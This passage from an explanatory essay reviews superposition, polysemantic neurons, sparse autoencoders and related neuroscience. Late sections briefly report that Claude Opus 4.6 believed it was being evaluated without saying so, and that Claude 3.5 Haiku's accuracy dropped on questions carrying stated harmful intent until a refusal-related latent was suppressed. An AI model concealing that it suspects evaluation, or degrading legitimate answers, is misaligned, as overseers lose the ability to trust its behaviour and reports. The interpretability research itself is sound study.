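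2. **Competition.** Feature benefit increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Weights above the threshold λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow and the rest shrink. As the direction's length approaches 1, the threshold rises, until only one weight is left. It is usually the one that started largest.
3. **Collision.** Any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about n²/2m pairs collide.
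4. **Outcome.** If the two weights have the same sign, each feature causes errors in the other's output, and training drives at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the error, so nothing pushes the features apart.

Half of the collisions have opposite signs, so in a layer of m neurons trained on n features, about n²/(4m) neurons should end up with two features. With 256 features, that is 64 neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096, even though the larger layer has sixteen neurons for every feature. The formula held fairly well when the researchers trained networks across this range.

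The formula implies that widening a layer enough to make superposition unnecessary may not eliminate its polysemantic neurons. Superposition is unnecessary once a layer has as many neurons as features. But with 10,000 features, the layer would need about 25 million neurons before the expected number shared by chance fell below one.

A neuron of this kind looks just like the earlier example of two features in one number, but the rest of the layer is different. If there are enough neurons for all the features and some neurons hold two, others must hold none. Finding unused neurons in the same layer as shared ones would therefore suggest that the sharing arose by chance, at least in a layer this simple.

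The mechanism is convincing in the toy model, but there are reasons to doubt that it explains many neurons in real networks. A commenter on the report suspected that the result depends on features never occurring together, and predicted that shared neurons would become much rarer if features sometimes did occur together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should measure the effect. They also note that L1 regularization is uncommon and isn't the main reason real networks have a privileged basis. According to Shi and colleagues, the later work found that noise during training can also preserve shared neurons.

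The toy model also doesn't fit the best-studied cases very well. The activation of 4e:55 rises for both cats and cars, a kind of collision that training breaks up in the toy model. The researchers suggest that such a pair could survive if the surrounding context distinguished the features. Their mechanism also drives each feature onto a single neuron, so it can't explain why InceptionV1 spreads its car signal over several dog neurons, though some other accident of training could.

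Rare co-occurrence doesn't distinguish superposition from accident, though it seemed to support superposition in the case of cats and cars. If features that rarely occur together share a neuron by accident, training also has little reason to separate them. For this reason, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes accidents of training, in a broad sense, as one of the most likely alternatives to superposition.

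The preliminary report proposes an experiment that could help show whether a neuron holds two features by accident or because the network is short of neurons. One would copy the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train the network a bit longer. If the sharing was an accident, each copy might take over one feature. But the copy also gives the network an extra neuron, so the features might separate even if the cause was a shortage. A fairer version would offset the extra neuron by removing one that does almost nothing from the same layer. The report leaves open whether the final weights are enough to tell the two causes apart or whether one also needs a record of the training.

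### French text and compound words

Apart from sparse autoencoders, the most direct evidence from trained language models comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2023), whose work Shi and colleagues review. An ordinary linear probe can draw on every neuron, so it doesn't show which neurons represent a property. Gurnee and colleagues limited each of their probes to a few neurons, then reduced the number. The feature is probably on a single neuron if that neuron predicts the property as well as many do, and is more likely to be spread out if the probe needs several.

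"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested for more than a hundred properties in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. In the middle layers, it found single neurons that detect contexts such as French text or program code. Switching off a French neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model barely depended on the neuron, even though it still detected French.

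In early layers, researchers found something closer to superposition. Some neurons distinguished a particular compound, such as "social security", from other word pairs that share one of its words, so they weren't just detecting "social" or "security". But they also responded to unrelated phrases, so no single neuron identified the compound. Adding up the activations of three neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the test.

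This result fits superposition well, since combinations of neurons also identify features in the toy models. It also makes some other explanations less likely. The researchers are less likely to have misread the neurons, because they chose the compound in advance instead of looking for a pattern in the examples that activated the neurons most. And if training had driven each feature onto a single neuron, we would not expect to need three neurons to identify one feature.

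But the result doesn't rule out that the layer has at least as many neurons as features. Each of the three neurons might detect one broader feature that nobody has recognised, and the compound might be the only phrase in the test that has all three features. The neurons would then be monosemantic, and their responses to other phrases would only look unrelated. The features might also lie along slanted directions without outnumbering the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues interpret their result as evidence of superposition, but they didn't try to show that the layer has more features than neurons.

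### How much each cause contributes

Several of these causes could operate in the same network, but Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how many polysemantic neurons each one accounts for in a trained model. They note that an earlier review, by Bereska and Gavves in 2024, also listed rotation and the effects of noise in training as competing explanations, and adopted superposition as a working hypothesis. Barez and colleagues think the chance mechanism may operate alongside superposition and does not necessarily replace it.

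*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues for considering other explanations, but acknowledges that it has no demonstrated example, in a real model, of a polysemantic neuron that superposition doesn't explain. Its guess is that superposition causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity that researchers see. That seems about right. The toy models show that it is plausible, and the compound-word neurons look much as we would expect if superposition caused them. But measuring the fraction would require a list of a real layer's features, which we can't get from polysemantic neurons alone.

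## The search for hidden features that followed

Superposition suggested a way to find the features in a real layer. If each activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a large set, researchers can search for a large set of directions that can rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Choosing these directions is an optimisation problem, and an older field called dictionary learning, in which the set of directions is the dictionary, already had methods for solving it.

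*Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes how the interpretability team at Anthropic, the AI company where several of the toy-model researchers worked, came to focus on this approach. The team's less systematic experiments on real models had been inconclusive. It hoped that a large-scale search would either find superposition in real models or give it a strong reason to doubt the approach.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

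The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to copy the activations of the network under study. It works in four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and record one layer's activations, h, at every token.
2. Calculate z = ReLU(Uh + b). The list z has one number for each direction in the dictionary, and it is usually many times longer than h.
3. Rebuild the activations as ĥ = Dz + c. Each column Dᵢ of D is one of the dictionary's directions, so ĥ is a sum of directions scaled by the numbers in z, plus a constant.
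4. Adjust U, b, D and c to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖Dᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the copy. The second is a penalty on activity in z, and λ sets its strength. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, include the length of each direction in the penalty because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the copy, by making the numbers in z small and the directions long. Many papers call the entries of z "features". Shi and colleagues call them "latents" because the method has to establish whether they match the network's own features.

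The earlier example of three colours in a plane shows what the penalty does. Pure green with a value of 2 has the activations (−1, 1.73). An autoencoder with latents for the red, green and blue directions rebuilds this point exactly with a single latent at 2. An autoencoder with latents for left, right, up and down along the neuron axes also rebuilds it exactly, but needs one latent at 1 and another at 1.73. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 2.73λ for the second, so it favours the colour directions, whereas reconstruction error alone would favour neither.

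The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the latents' values. If a latent with a direction of length 1 should have the value t, the loss is lowest at t − λ/2. A later design called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest latents for each input.

Step 2, the encoder, is deliberately simple because the network itself may be unable to use features that only a slower search could find. Shi and colleagues note that no one has yet tested this argument empirically.

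### From toy data to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations, which they built from known directions in superposition. For each true direction, they found the closest learned direction and measured the overlap, then averaged the overlaps, so that a score of 1 would mean perfect recovery. With suitable settings, the autoencoders recovered the directions well. But someone has to choose how many directions an autoencoder learns, and in a real network the true directions are unknown, so this score cannot guide the choice.

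Anthropic tested one possible solution on sparse artificial features in 32 dimensions. For each dictionary, the team compared the error with the total information needed to write down the directions and the latents. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but sparser latents take less. The best trade-offs came from dictionaries with the true number of directions. The team wrote that a similar result in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

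Two groups applied the method to small language models in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They scored descriptions of the latents much as OpenAI had scored descriptions of neurons, and the latents scored higher than neurons or random directions. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and learned dictionaries several times larger, including one with 4,096 latents. Some of these latents responded to a clearly defined kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. For these latents, the group checked how much more likely that kind of text was when the latent was active.

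By comparison, the median neuron in the same model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, according to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

It was unclear whether this method would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues applied it to the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, training dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to discussions of brain science. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images even though the autoencoders were trained only on text. Raising or lowering selected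 latents changed the model's output in ways that matched their descriptions.

The researchers chose their clearest examples for being easy to interpret, so those examples are weak evidence about the average latent. In a sample of ten million tokens, 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never became active, which leaves about 12 million working latents in the largest. Later training methods mostly solved the problem of inactive latents. Shi and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI kept the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

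### Split and absorbed features

Anthropic worried in its May 2023 notes that its dictionaries might be "a convenient lens" rather than the truth about the models. The failures researchers have found since then mostly justify that worry.

A larger dictionary often splits one latent into several more specific ones. Cunningham and colleagues saw this with a latent for apostrophes and interpreted the new latents as finer features. This could be right, since "dog" does divide into breeds. But Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, showed that splitting can also occur when the true features have no finer parts. Their artificial data consisted of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, one for each true feature. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

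A general latent can also fail to respond to some cases it should cover. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for words that begin with S. It stayed at zero on "short", which had a separate latent in the dictionary. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much worse at identifying the word's first letter, so this latent carried the information about the letter instead of the general one. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

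The loss can favor absorption. Suppose "begins with S" and "is the word short" have orthogonal directions of length 1. A dictionary whose latents match these features uses both latents for the word "short", at a penalty of 2λ. If the latent for "short" instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activations just as accurately by itself, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate the S latent would not notice the absorption, because every example would still begin with S.

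Newer designs reduce some of these problems. Matryoshka autoencoders, for instance, must also reconstruct the activations using only the first part of the dictionary, so general latents can't omit cases that more specific latents cover. On the first-letter test, this cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. The design also imposes a hierarchy on the features, whether or not the network has one.

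Dictionaries can also depend on the random numbers used to start training. In a test by Leask and colleagues, 94% of the directions in one dictionary had a counterpart in a second with an overlap of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that don't reappear mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns and contribute little to the copy. As a group, though, these latents occupied much the same subspaces each time. Different runs therefore seem to find the same space but different axes within it. This is a milder problem than finding different information, but a description of one such latent may still not apply to anything in the next dictionary.

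### Good scores with random directions

If interpretable latents reflect what a network has learned, an untrained network should yield far fewer. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with a model that had learned chess from lists of moves, because latents can be checked against the known state of the board. According to Shi and colleagues, the best autoencoder dictionaries scored 0.48 for covering properties of the board and 0.85 for reconstructing it. Dictionaries from an untrained model with the same design scored 0.11 and 0.01. The autoencoders had therefore found something that the model learned, though linear probes did better, scoring 0.98 on both tests.

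Tests on ordinary language models have no such answer key and distinguish the cases less well. On one standard test, which checks whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts unaffected, an untrained model scored higher than a trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and prevented part of the autoencoder from learning. They froze the dictionary's directions at random values, froze the encoder instead, or required each direction to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Shi and colleagues summarise the results:

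| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when a latent is active from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing specific answers by editing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are uncomfortably close, which is a problem mainly for the tests. A test that random directions nearly pass can't show that training found the right ones. The last of the three restrictions, an overlap of 0.8, still lets a direction turn by up to 37°, so one that starts at right angles to a real feature can end up with an overlap of 0.6 with it. Frozen directions can't move, but the encoder and the biases could still learn to use them well.

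Some tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from those with frozen directions. In one, GPT-2 had to work out who receives something in a sentence, and Makelov and colleagues tried to change its answer by editing a couple of latents. The dictionaries with frozen directions did markedly worse.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery directly, with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and dictionaries of 3,200 latents. Two common autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had an overlap of 0.8 or more with a learned direction. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting. Still, an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the true directions, so the 65% of variance explained in Claude 3 Sonnet is much weaker evidence that the autoencoders found the model's own features.

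### What a large dictionary proves

Templeton and colleagues assumed superposition and chose dictionary learning for that reason. Their largest dictionary has far more working latents than the residual stream of any known language model has dimensions, but this doesn't confirm the assumption. The researchers chose the dictionary's size, and a layer without superposition can also produce more working latents than it has dimensions.

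For example, suppose a layer has one neuron for "begins with S" and one for "is an adjective", and each feature is either present or absent. A dictionary with three latents can have one for S-words that aren't adjectives, one for adjectives that don't begin with S, and one for adjectives that do. Each latent has a clear meaning, only one is active at a time, and together they reconstruct the layer's activations perfectly. The penalty is also lower than with two latents, because it falls from 2λ to 1.41λ for an S-adjective. The dictionary therefore has three interpretable directions in two dimensions, even though the layer has only two features and they don't overlap.

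To support superposition, researchers would need to find more features than dimensions, show that the count doesn't keep growing with the dictionary, and show that the network uses these features separately. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) have come closest to a stable count, using a method that divides a network's weights into components instead of its activations into directions. In a four-layer language model, they found about 6,500 to 7,000 components in use, whether they allowed half as many components as in their main experiment or four times as many. But these components are pieces of computation from across the whole network, so the count doesn't show whether any one layer has more features than dimensions.

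The dictionaries still provide some support for superposition. Anthropic's team had said in advance that the search might count against its approach, and the team could easily have found few directions with a clear meaning, or none that changed the model's behaviour. Superposition predicts the team's results, but so do some weaker assumptions, such as that activations have sparse structure and many concepts have directions.

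### Changed priorities at DeepMind and Anthropic

Many researchers cared less about this inference than about whether the latents were useful. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the latents had not been useful enough. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples, ordinary linear probes on the activations worked better than probes on the latents. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after spending most of 2024 on them, as Neel Nanda described in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a broader move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards making measurable progress on specific safety problems.

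Other comparisons from 2025 also favoured simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data, where a ready-made set of concepts ought to help most, and probes on latents did worse on average in every setting. Wu and colleagues tried to make models talk about given concepts and scored the results from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, while using latents scored 0.165. The choice of latent seems to explain part of this gap, since Shi and colleagues report much better results from a later study that chose latents using labelled examples.

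Researchers at Anthropic continued to find uses for dictionaries. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% of them when each came with a statement of harmful intent. Turning down one latent related to refusal raised its accuracy to 93%. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), from June, still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and introduces a new variant.

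By then Anthropic also had a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This is still an autoencoder, but text replaces the list of latents, so nobody has to choose the number of features. Anthropic used the method when checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

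On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted its main focus. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, whereas translating activations into text looks tractable. The team also changed focus because models have misbehaved in ways that someone needs to investigate, and because they increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may no longer be enough.

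These decisions are much stronger evidence against the tool, and against the hope of a complete list of features, than against superposition. If a linear probe detects harmful intent better than the latents do, the information is in the activations and the dictionary has failed to isolate it. Absorption and splitting can both occur in data without superposition, so they can't be evidence about whether a network uses it. Lindsey's reasons are about what is urgent and feasible, not about what researchers found in networks.

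These failures still cast some doubt on superposition, which implies a definite set of sparse features that the right method could recover. Each failure has its own explanation, but if better methods also keep producing lists of features that depend on the size of the dictionary, it will become harder to believe that such a set exists.

### A challenge to the original evidence

Nick Cammarata, who found InceptionV1's car circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, challenges the concept of superposition much more directly. Now at the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that they misread the circuit: the car signal spreads over dog neurons, but nothing later in the network uses that combination to recover it. If this is correct, the circuit fails the recovery condition, and the example that introduced superposition was never a case of it. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit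 that would serve as an example.

Cammarata blames the messy late layers of InceptionV1 on ordinary flaws in its architecture, made to look worse by weak tools. Newer architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. Cammarata argues that the remaining mixtures mostly grow step by step from one meaning. In a language model, for instance, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and found that about 90% of these sides had one main role.

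Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the exact percentages depend on how one treats weak activations. That matters a great deal because superposition predicts that many neurons will seem to respond to one feature at their strongest activations and to several at weaker ones. The experiment with different sizes is harder to reconcile with superposition, because a shortage of neurons produces mixtures of unrelated features in the toy models but apparently did not in these image models.

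Even if each neuron represents a single feature, the residual stream may still hold features in superposition. A language model's feed-forward layers usually have several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and each neuron adds its output to the stream along its own direction. If nearly every neuron detects something different, and later layers can separate these contributions, the stream must hold more features than it has dimensions. Cammarata's evidence would then count against superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, but not against superposition in the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues looked for it.

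## What neuroscience and cognitive science already had

The idea that one neuron helps to represent many things is decades older than InceptionV1. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) begin with the most obvious scheme, a local representation, in which a network uses one unit for each thing it represents. They remark that many people assumed this was the best way to use such a network. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define a distributed representation as one in which many neurons represent each concept and each neuron helps to represent many concepts.

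Someone who thought networks work this way would have expected neuron 4e:55, and might have found the curve detectors more surprising. But the definition doesn't explain why a network would combine cats with cars in particular, and it doesn't require more concepts than neurons. The word also had several meanings. The encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation* lists a number of them, and *Local versus distributed* (2005) argues that both terms are easy to misinterpret and describe neural codes poorly.

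### Four shapes in four colours

Thorpe (1989) describes four ways to encode sixteen items, four shapes in each of four colours, using neurons that are either on or off. He calls these codes local, semi-local, semi-distributed and highly distributed. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, uses the example to compare the older idea with superposition.

The codes differ in how many neurons they need and in what a later neuron can read from them. Suppose that one item is present at a time, and that the later neuron takes a weighted sum and turns on if the sum passes a threshold. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of items to which it might respond, and one can count how many of these are within its reach:

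| Code | Neurons | Sets a later neuron can single out |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 65,536 |
| Semi-local | 8 | 6,902 |
| Semi-distributed (one version) | 6 | 6,902 |
| Highly distributed | 4 | 1,882 |

The local code has a neuron for red circles, another for red squares and so on. It needs many neurons, but a later neuron can respond to any set of items by giving a positive weight to each item in the set. The code can also represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. A linear probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the four neurons for red items, although Olah doubts that such a layer has a feature for red.

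The semi-local code has four neurons for colours and four for shapes, so each item turns on two. To pick out red circles, a later neuron can give "red" and "circle" a weight of 1 each and set the threshold at 1.5. But it can't respond to red circles and green triangles while ignoring red triangles and green circles. The sums for the first two items add up to the same total as the sums for the other two, whatever the weights, so the first two can't both be above the threshold while the others are both below it. Ruling out every set with this kind of crossed pattern leaves 6,902 sets.

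The highly distributed code gives each item one of the sixteen on-off patterns of four neurons. Each neuron is on for eight items, so all four are very polysemantic. A later neuron can still pick out any single item, but if the patterns are assigned at random, it has only about a one in twenty chance of being able to pick out all the red ones. If two neurons instead record the colour and two the shape, a later neuron can pick out any colour or shape. The code also fails when two items are present. If a red circle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, turning on the neurons for both gives 0111, which is another item's pattern.

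In the semi-distributed code, colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes. In Olah's description, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. One way to complete such a code uses six neurons. Green turns on A and B, red turns on A and C, blue turns on B and C, and black turns on none of the three, while D, E and F do the same for shapes. Neuron A then responds to both green and red. But A + B − C is 2 for green and 0 for every other colour, so a later neuron can still distinguish green from the other colours.

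This six-neuron version allows the same 6,902 sets as the eight-neuron code. Sharing neurons loses nothing here because only one colour is ever present. If any two of red, green and blue appeared together, A, B and C would all be on, and only the eight-neuron code would show which two were there.

### Composition against superposition

People traditionally placed these codes on a single scale from local to distributed. Olah argues that this scale mixes up two separate strategies. Going from sixteen neurons to eight uses composition, representing each item as a combination of independent features such as "red" and "circle". Going from sixteen to four uses superposition. The features are still whole items like "red circle", but there are more features than neurons. The semi-distributed code uses both strategies.

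The two strategies share the same limited set of activity patterns. Twenty on-off neurons have 2²⁰ patterns, a little over a million. If features can occur in any combination, n features need 2ⁿ patterns, so the neurons can represent only 20 features. The limit rises to 1,447 if at most two features can be present at once, and to more than a million if only one can. These limits come only from counting patterns, and a simple decoder might not be able to tell all the patterns apart. Olah notes that reading features out of superposition requires a nonlinear function.

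This is the toy models' argument about sparsity, expressed as a count of patterns. It also matters for the common claim that distributed representations let a network both generalise and represent more things than it has neurons. Generalisation comes from composition, so a network with features for "purple" and "square" can represent a purple square it has never seen. The extra capacity comes from superposition, and getting more of one benefit generally means giving up some of the other.

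Olah thinks that people in machine learning often mean composition when they talk about distributed representations. If so, that idea doesn't explain polysemantic neurons, since the neuron for red in the eight-neuron code responds only to red things. Explaining polysemantic neurons requires either superposition or what Olah calls a trivial third sense of "distributed", in which the features lie at an angle to the neurons, as in a rotated layer. Olah doesn't claim to be the first to draw this distinction and asks readers to point out earlier work that did.

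### Neurons in the prefrontal cortex

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity" and have had the tools to study it for only a decade or two.

The best-known study is *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013). It analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory, while monkeys did a task that required remembering a sequence of objects. The neurons responded to mixtures of several aspects of the task, in ways that looked disordered and were hard to interpret. Yet the researchers could still read each aspect from the population as a whole, even after removing each individual neuron's preference for it.

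Rigotti and colleagues also proposed that the mixing exists because it lets a later neuron single out more sets of inputs. Thorpe's example can illustrate this, using only red and green circles and triangles. Neuron x is on for red and neuron y is on for circles, so the four items lie at the corners of a square. As before, no weighted sum of x and y separates red circles and green triangles from the other two. A later neuron can separate them if we add a neuron q that is on only for red circles, because the sum 2q − x − y is 0 for red circles and green triangles and −1 for the others. The four items now lie at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the later neuron can single out all 16 possible sets of them instead of 14.

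The mixture has to be nonlinear for this to work. A neuron that only averaged x and y would add nothing, because a later neuron could calculate that average itself. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) reports that recordings have shown little linear mixing, and uses the term "mixed selectivity" only for the nonlinear kind.

Rigotti and colleagues measured this advantage by estimating how many dimensions the population's activity occupied across the task conditions. According to Shi and colleagues, the estimate reached its maximum once the researchers had enlarged the recorded population by resampling. It stayed below the maximum for a simulated population with the same amount of noise in which each neuron responded to one variable. The number of dimensions also collapsed on trials in which the monkeys made mistakes. That makes it more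 likely that the mixing matters for behaviour, though a lapse of attention could cause both the mistake and the collapse.

Rigotti and colleagues asked which classifications a later neuron could make, which is a different question from the one superposition addresses. For their question, it helps if activity has more dimensions than the task has variables, as in the example above, which used three neurons for two variables. Superposition is about recovering more features than there are dimensions. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that neuroscientists usually assume the opposite, that there are fewer underlying factors than neurons.

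Mixed selectivity therefore gives a reason to mix features even when neurons are plentiful, which superposition doesn't. But it's a less natural explanation of 4e:55, because neuron q responds when red and circle occur together, whereas 4e:55 responds to a cat even when no car is present. A later layer could conceivably need a neuron like 4e:55 for some classification, but nobody seems to have found a layer that does.

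### What mixing costs

Recovering the original variables can be harder when neurons mix them. Orhan and Ma studied this in 2015, and Shi and colleagues review their analysis. In a very simplified version, two neurons each record a different variable, with independent noise of the same size. If they instead record the weighted averages 0.7s₁ + 0.3s₂ and 0.3s₁ + 0.7s₂, the best estimate of s₁ that is correct on average is 1.75 times the first activation minus 0.75 times the second. The variance of this estimate's noise is 1.75² + 0.75², or about 3.6 times the variance without mixing. There are still as many neurons as variables, so the loss doesn't come from having too few neurons.

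Orhan and Ma modelled neurons with tuning curves, which give a neuron's response to each value of a stimulus. In their numerical comparisons, mixing the responses to two stimuli did more damage than either halving the strength of the neurons' responses or doubling their variability relative to the average. The damage depended on the overlap between the two sets of responses, which resembles interference between feature directions.

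The resemblance is limited because every variable in their model has a value on every trial, so nothing is sparse. They also considered only unbiased and linear estimators, which excludes the ReLU decoder of the toy models. Their result is therefore closer to the one for linear toy models, and it doesn't show that mixing is a disadvantage when features are sparse and the decoder is nonlinear.

Nonlinear mixing can even make a population more reliable. Johnston and colleagues (2020) compared populations that used the same number of spikes, the electrical pulses with which neurons signal, and found far fewer decoding errors when neurons responded to particular combinations of features. For example, a neuron that responds only to red circles makes them easier to tell from everything else. This is consistent with Orhan and Ma's results because they studied neurons that average their inputs, which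 blurs the variables together.

It is risky to treat mixed selectivity as evidence for superposition, because a population with many more neurons than task variables can show strong mixed selectivity without any superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) takes this risk when it cites mixed selectivity in brains as part of its motivation for assuming that neural systems operate in superposition.

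### Vectors designed to overlap

In another line of work, cognitive scientists and engineers deliberately put overlapping vectors into the same space. They wanted networks that could handle structured information, such as which object has which colour, and developed a family of methods now known as vector symbolic architectures. Smolensky, Plate and Kanerva were among the main contributors. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) calls the approach "computing in superposition" and lists other names for it, including hyperdimensional computing and holographic reduced representation.

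As *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) explains, the designer gives each concept a random vector in a space with many dimensions, where random vectors are nearly orthogonal, and keeps these vectors in a codebook. The sum of several vectors represents a set of concepts. The sum resembles each vector that was added, so comparing it with every vector in the codebook shows which concepts are in the set.

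The arithmetic is similar to that for features in a layer. Suppose ten random vectors, each with 1,000 entries and length 1, are added together. The dot product of the sum with any vector is about 1 if that vector is in the set and about 0 if it isn't, with a typical error of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, checking a codebook of 100,000 such vectors should give no false matches. If the sum contains fifty vectors, the typical error rises to 0.22, and the same check would give more than a thousand false matches.

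This tradition already had nearly everything in the definition of superposition: more vectors than dimensions, a decoder, and errors that grow with the number of items present. But a designer chose the vectors, so no one had to explain why training would produce them. The vectors also spread each concept evenly over all their entries. If InceptionV1 worked like that, every neuron would respond to many unrelated things and there would be no curve detectors. The toy models also explain which features share neurons and which get their own.

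### Which colour goes with which shape

Vector symbolic architectures also address what neuroscientists call the binding problem, which the superposition literature mostly leaves aside. If a layer represents a red circle and a blue square by adding the vectors for "red", "circle", "blue" and "square", the sum is the same as for a blue circle and a red square.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, review the proposed solutions. Smolensky's is to multiply every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a table called the outer product. The scene becomes

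M = red·circleᵀ + blue·squareᵀ

Multiplying M by the vector for "circle" retrieves the circle's colour. The first term gives "red" times the overlap of "circle" with itself, which is 1. The second gives "blue" times the overlap of "square" with "circle", which is close to 0, so the result is roughly "red".

The drawback is size, since binding two vectors of 1,000 numbers takes a table of a million. Wattenberg and Viégas describe much of the later work as a set of tricks for avoiding this. Plate compressed the table back to the length of the original vectors, which introduced some error. Kanerva used vectors of zeros and ones. To bind 1011 to 0110, for example, one can rotate the second vector one place to the right to get 0011, then put a 1 wherever the result differs from 1011 and a 0 elsewhere, which gives 1000. Comparing 1000 with 0011 in the same way recovers the first vector, 1011.

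Wattenberg and Viégas argue that interpretability researchers should learn from these schemes because the usual search for features could give misleading results on a network that used one. Suppose a layer of a language model multiplies its information about the previous word by a fixed matrix A, then adds the result to its record of the current word. If v is the direction for "toxic", the layer has two directions for toxicity, v for the current word and Av for the previous one. A sparse autoencoder would probably list them as separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features, and suggest that they could help explain why the best direction for detecting a property is sometimes not the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

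The problem would be worse with outer products, because a thousand features could produce up to a million bound pairs, each with its own direction. Many pairs would be too rare for a dictionary to find, and others would look like over-specific versions of one concept. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the dictionary from *Towards Monosemanticity* had latents for prepositions in scientific text and in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general.

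If they are right, some of the splitting described earlier reflects how the network composes its features, and a long list of latents overstates the number of basic features. The hypothesis is useful but has little evidence behind it so far. Their argument relies on idealised settings, and the evidence that trained networks use vector symbolic schemes is mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, had largely negative results, while recurrent networks, an older type of language model, show some signs of outer-product structure. Adding transformed vectors, as in the example with A, fits more easily with how current language models work.

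### How often features occur together

Elhage and colleagues treat the probability that features occur together as a central concept, and they had not seen it treated that way in the neural coding research they knew. In Thorpe's example, an item always has exactly one colour and one shape. In Orhan and Ma's model, all the variables are always present. In a vector symbolic architecture, the number of vectors in a sum matters a great deal, but the designer decides how many to add.

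Elhage and colleagues leave the binding problem aside, and ask only how often "red" and "blue" are present at the same time.

Whether features in a brain can share neurons could depend on how often they are active together. Some visual neurons represent spatial frequencies, meaning how fine or coarse the pattern in an image is. These neurons have to handle white noise, which contains every frequency at once, so the frequencies would be poor candidates for sharing neurons. An animal faced with several well-separated targets can reach for only one at a time, so the targets could share many of the same neurons.

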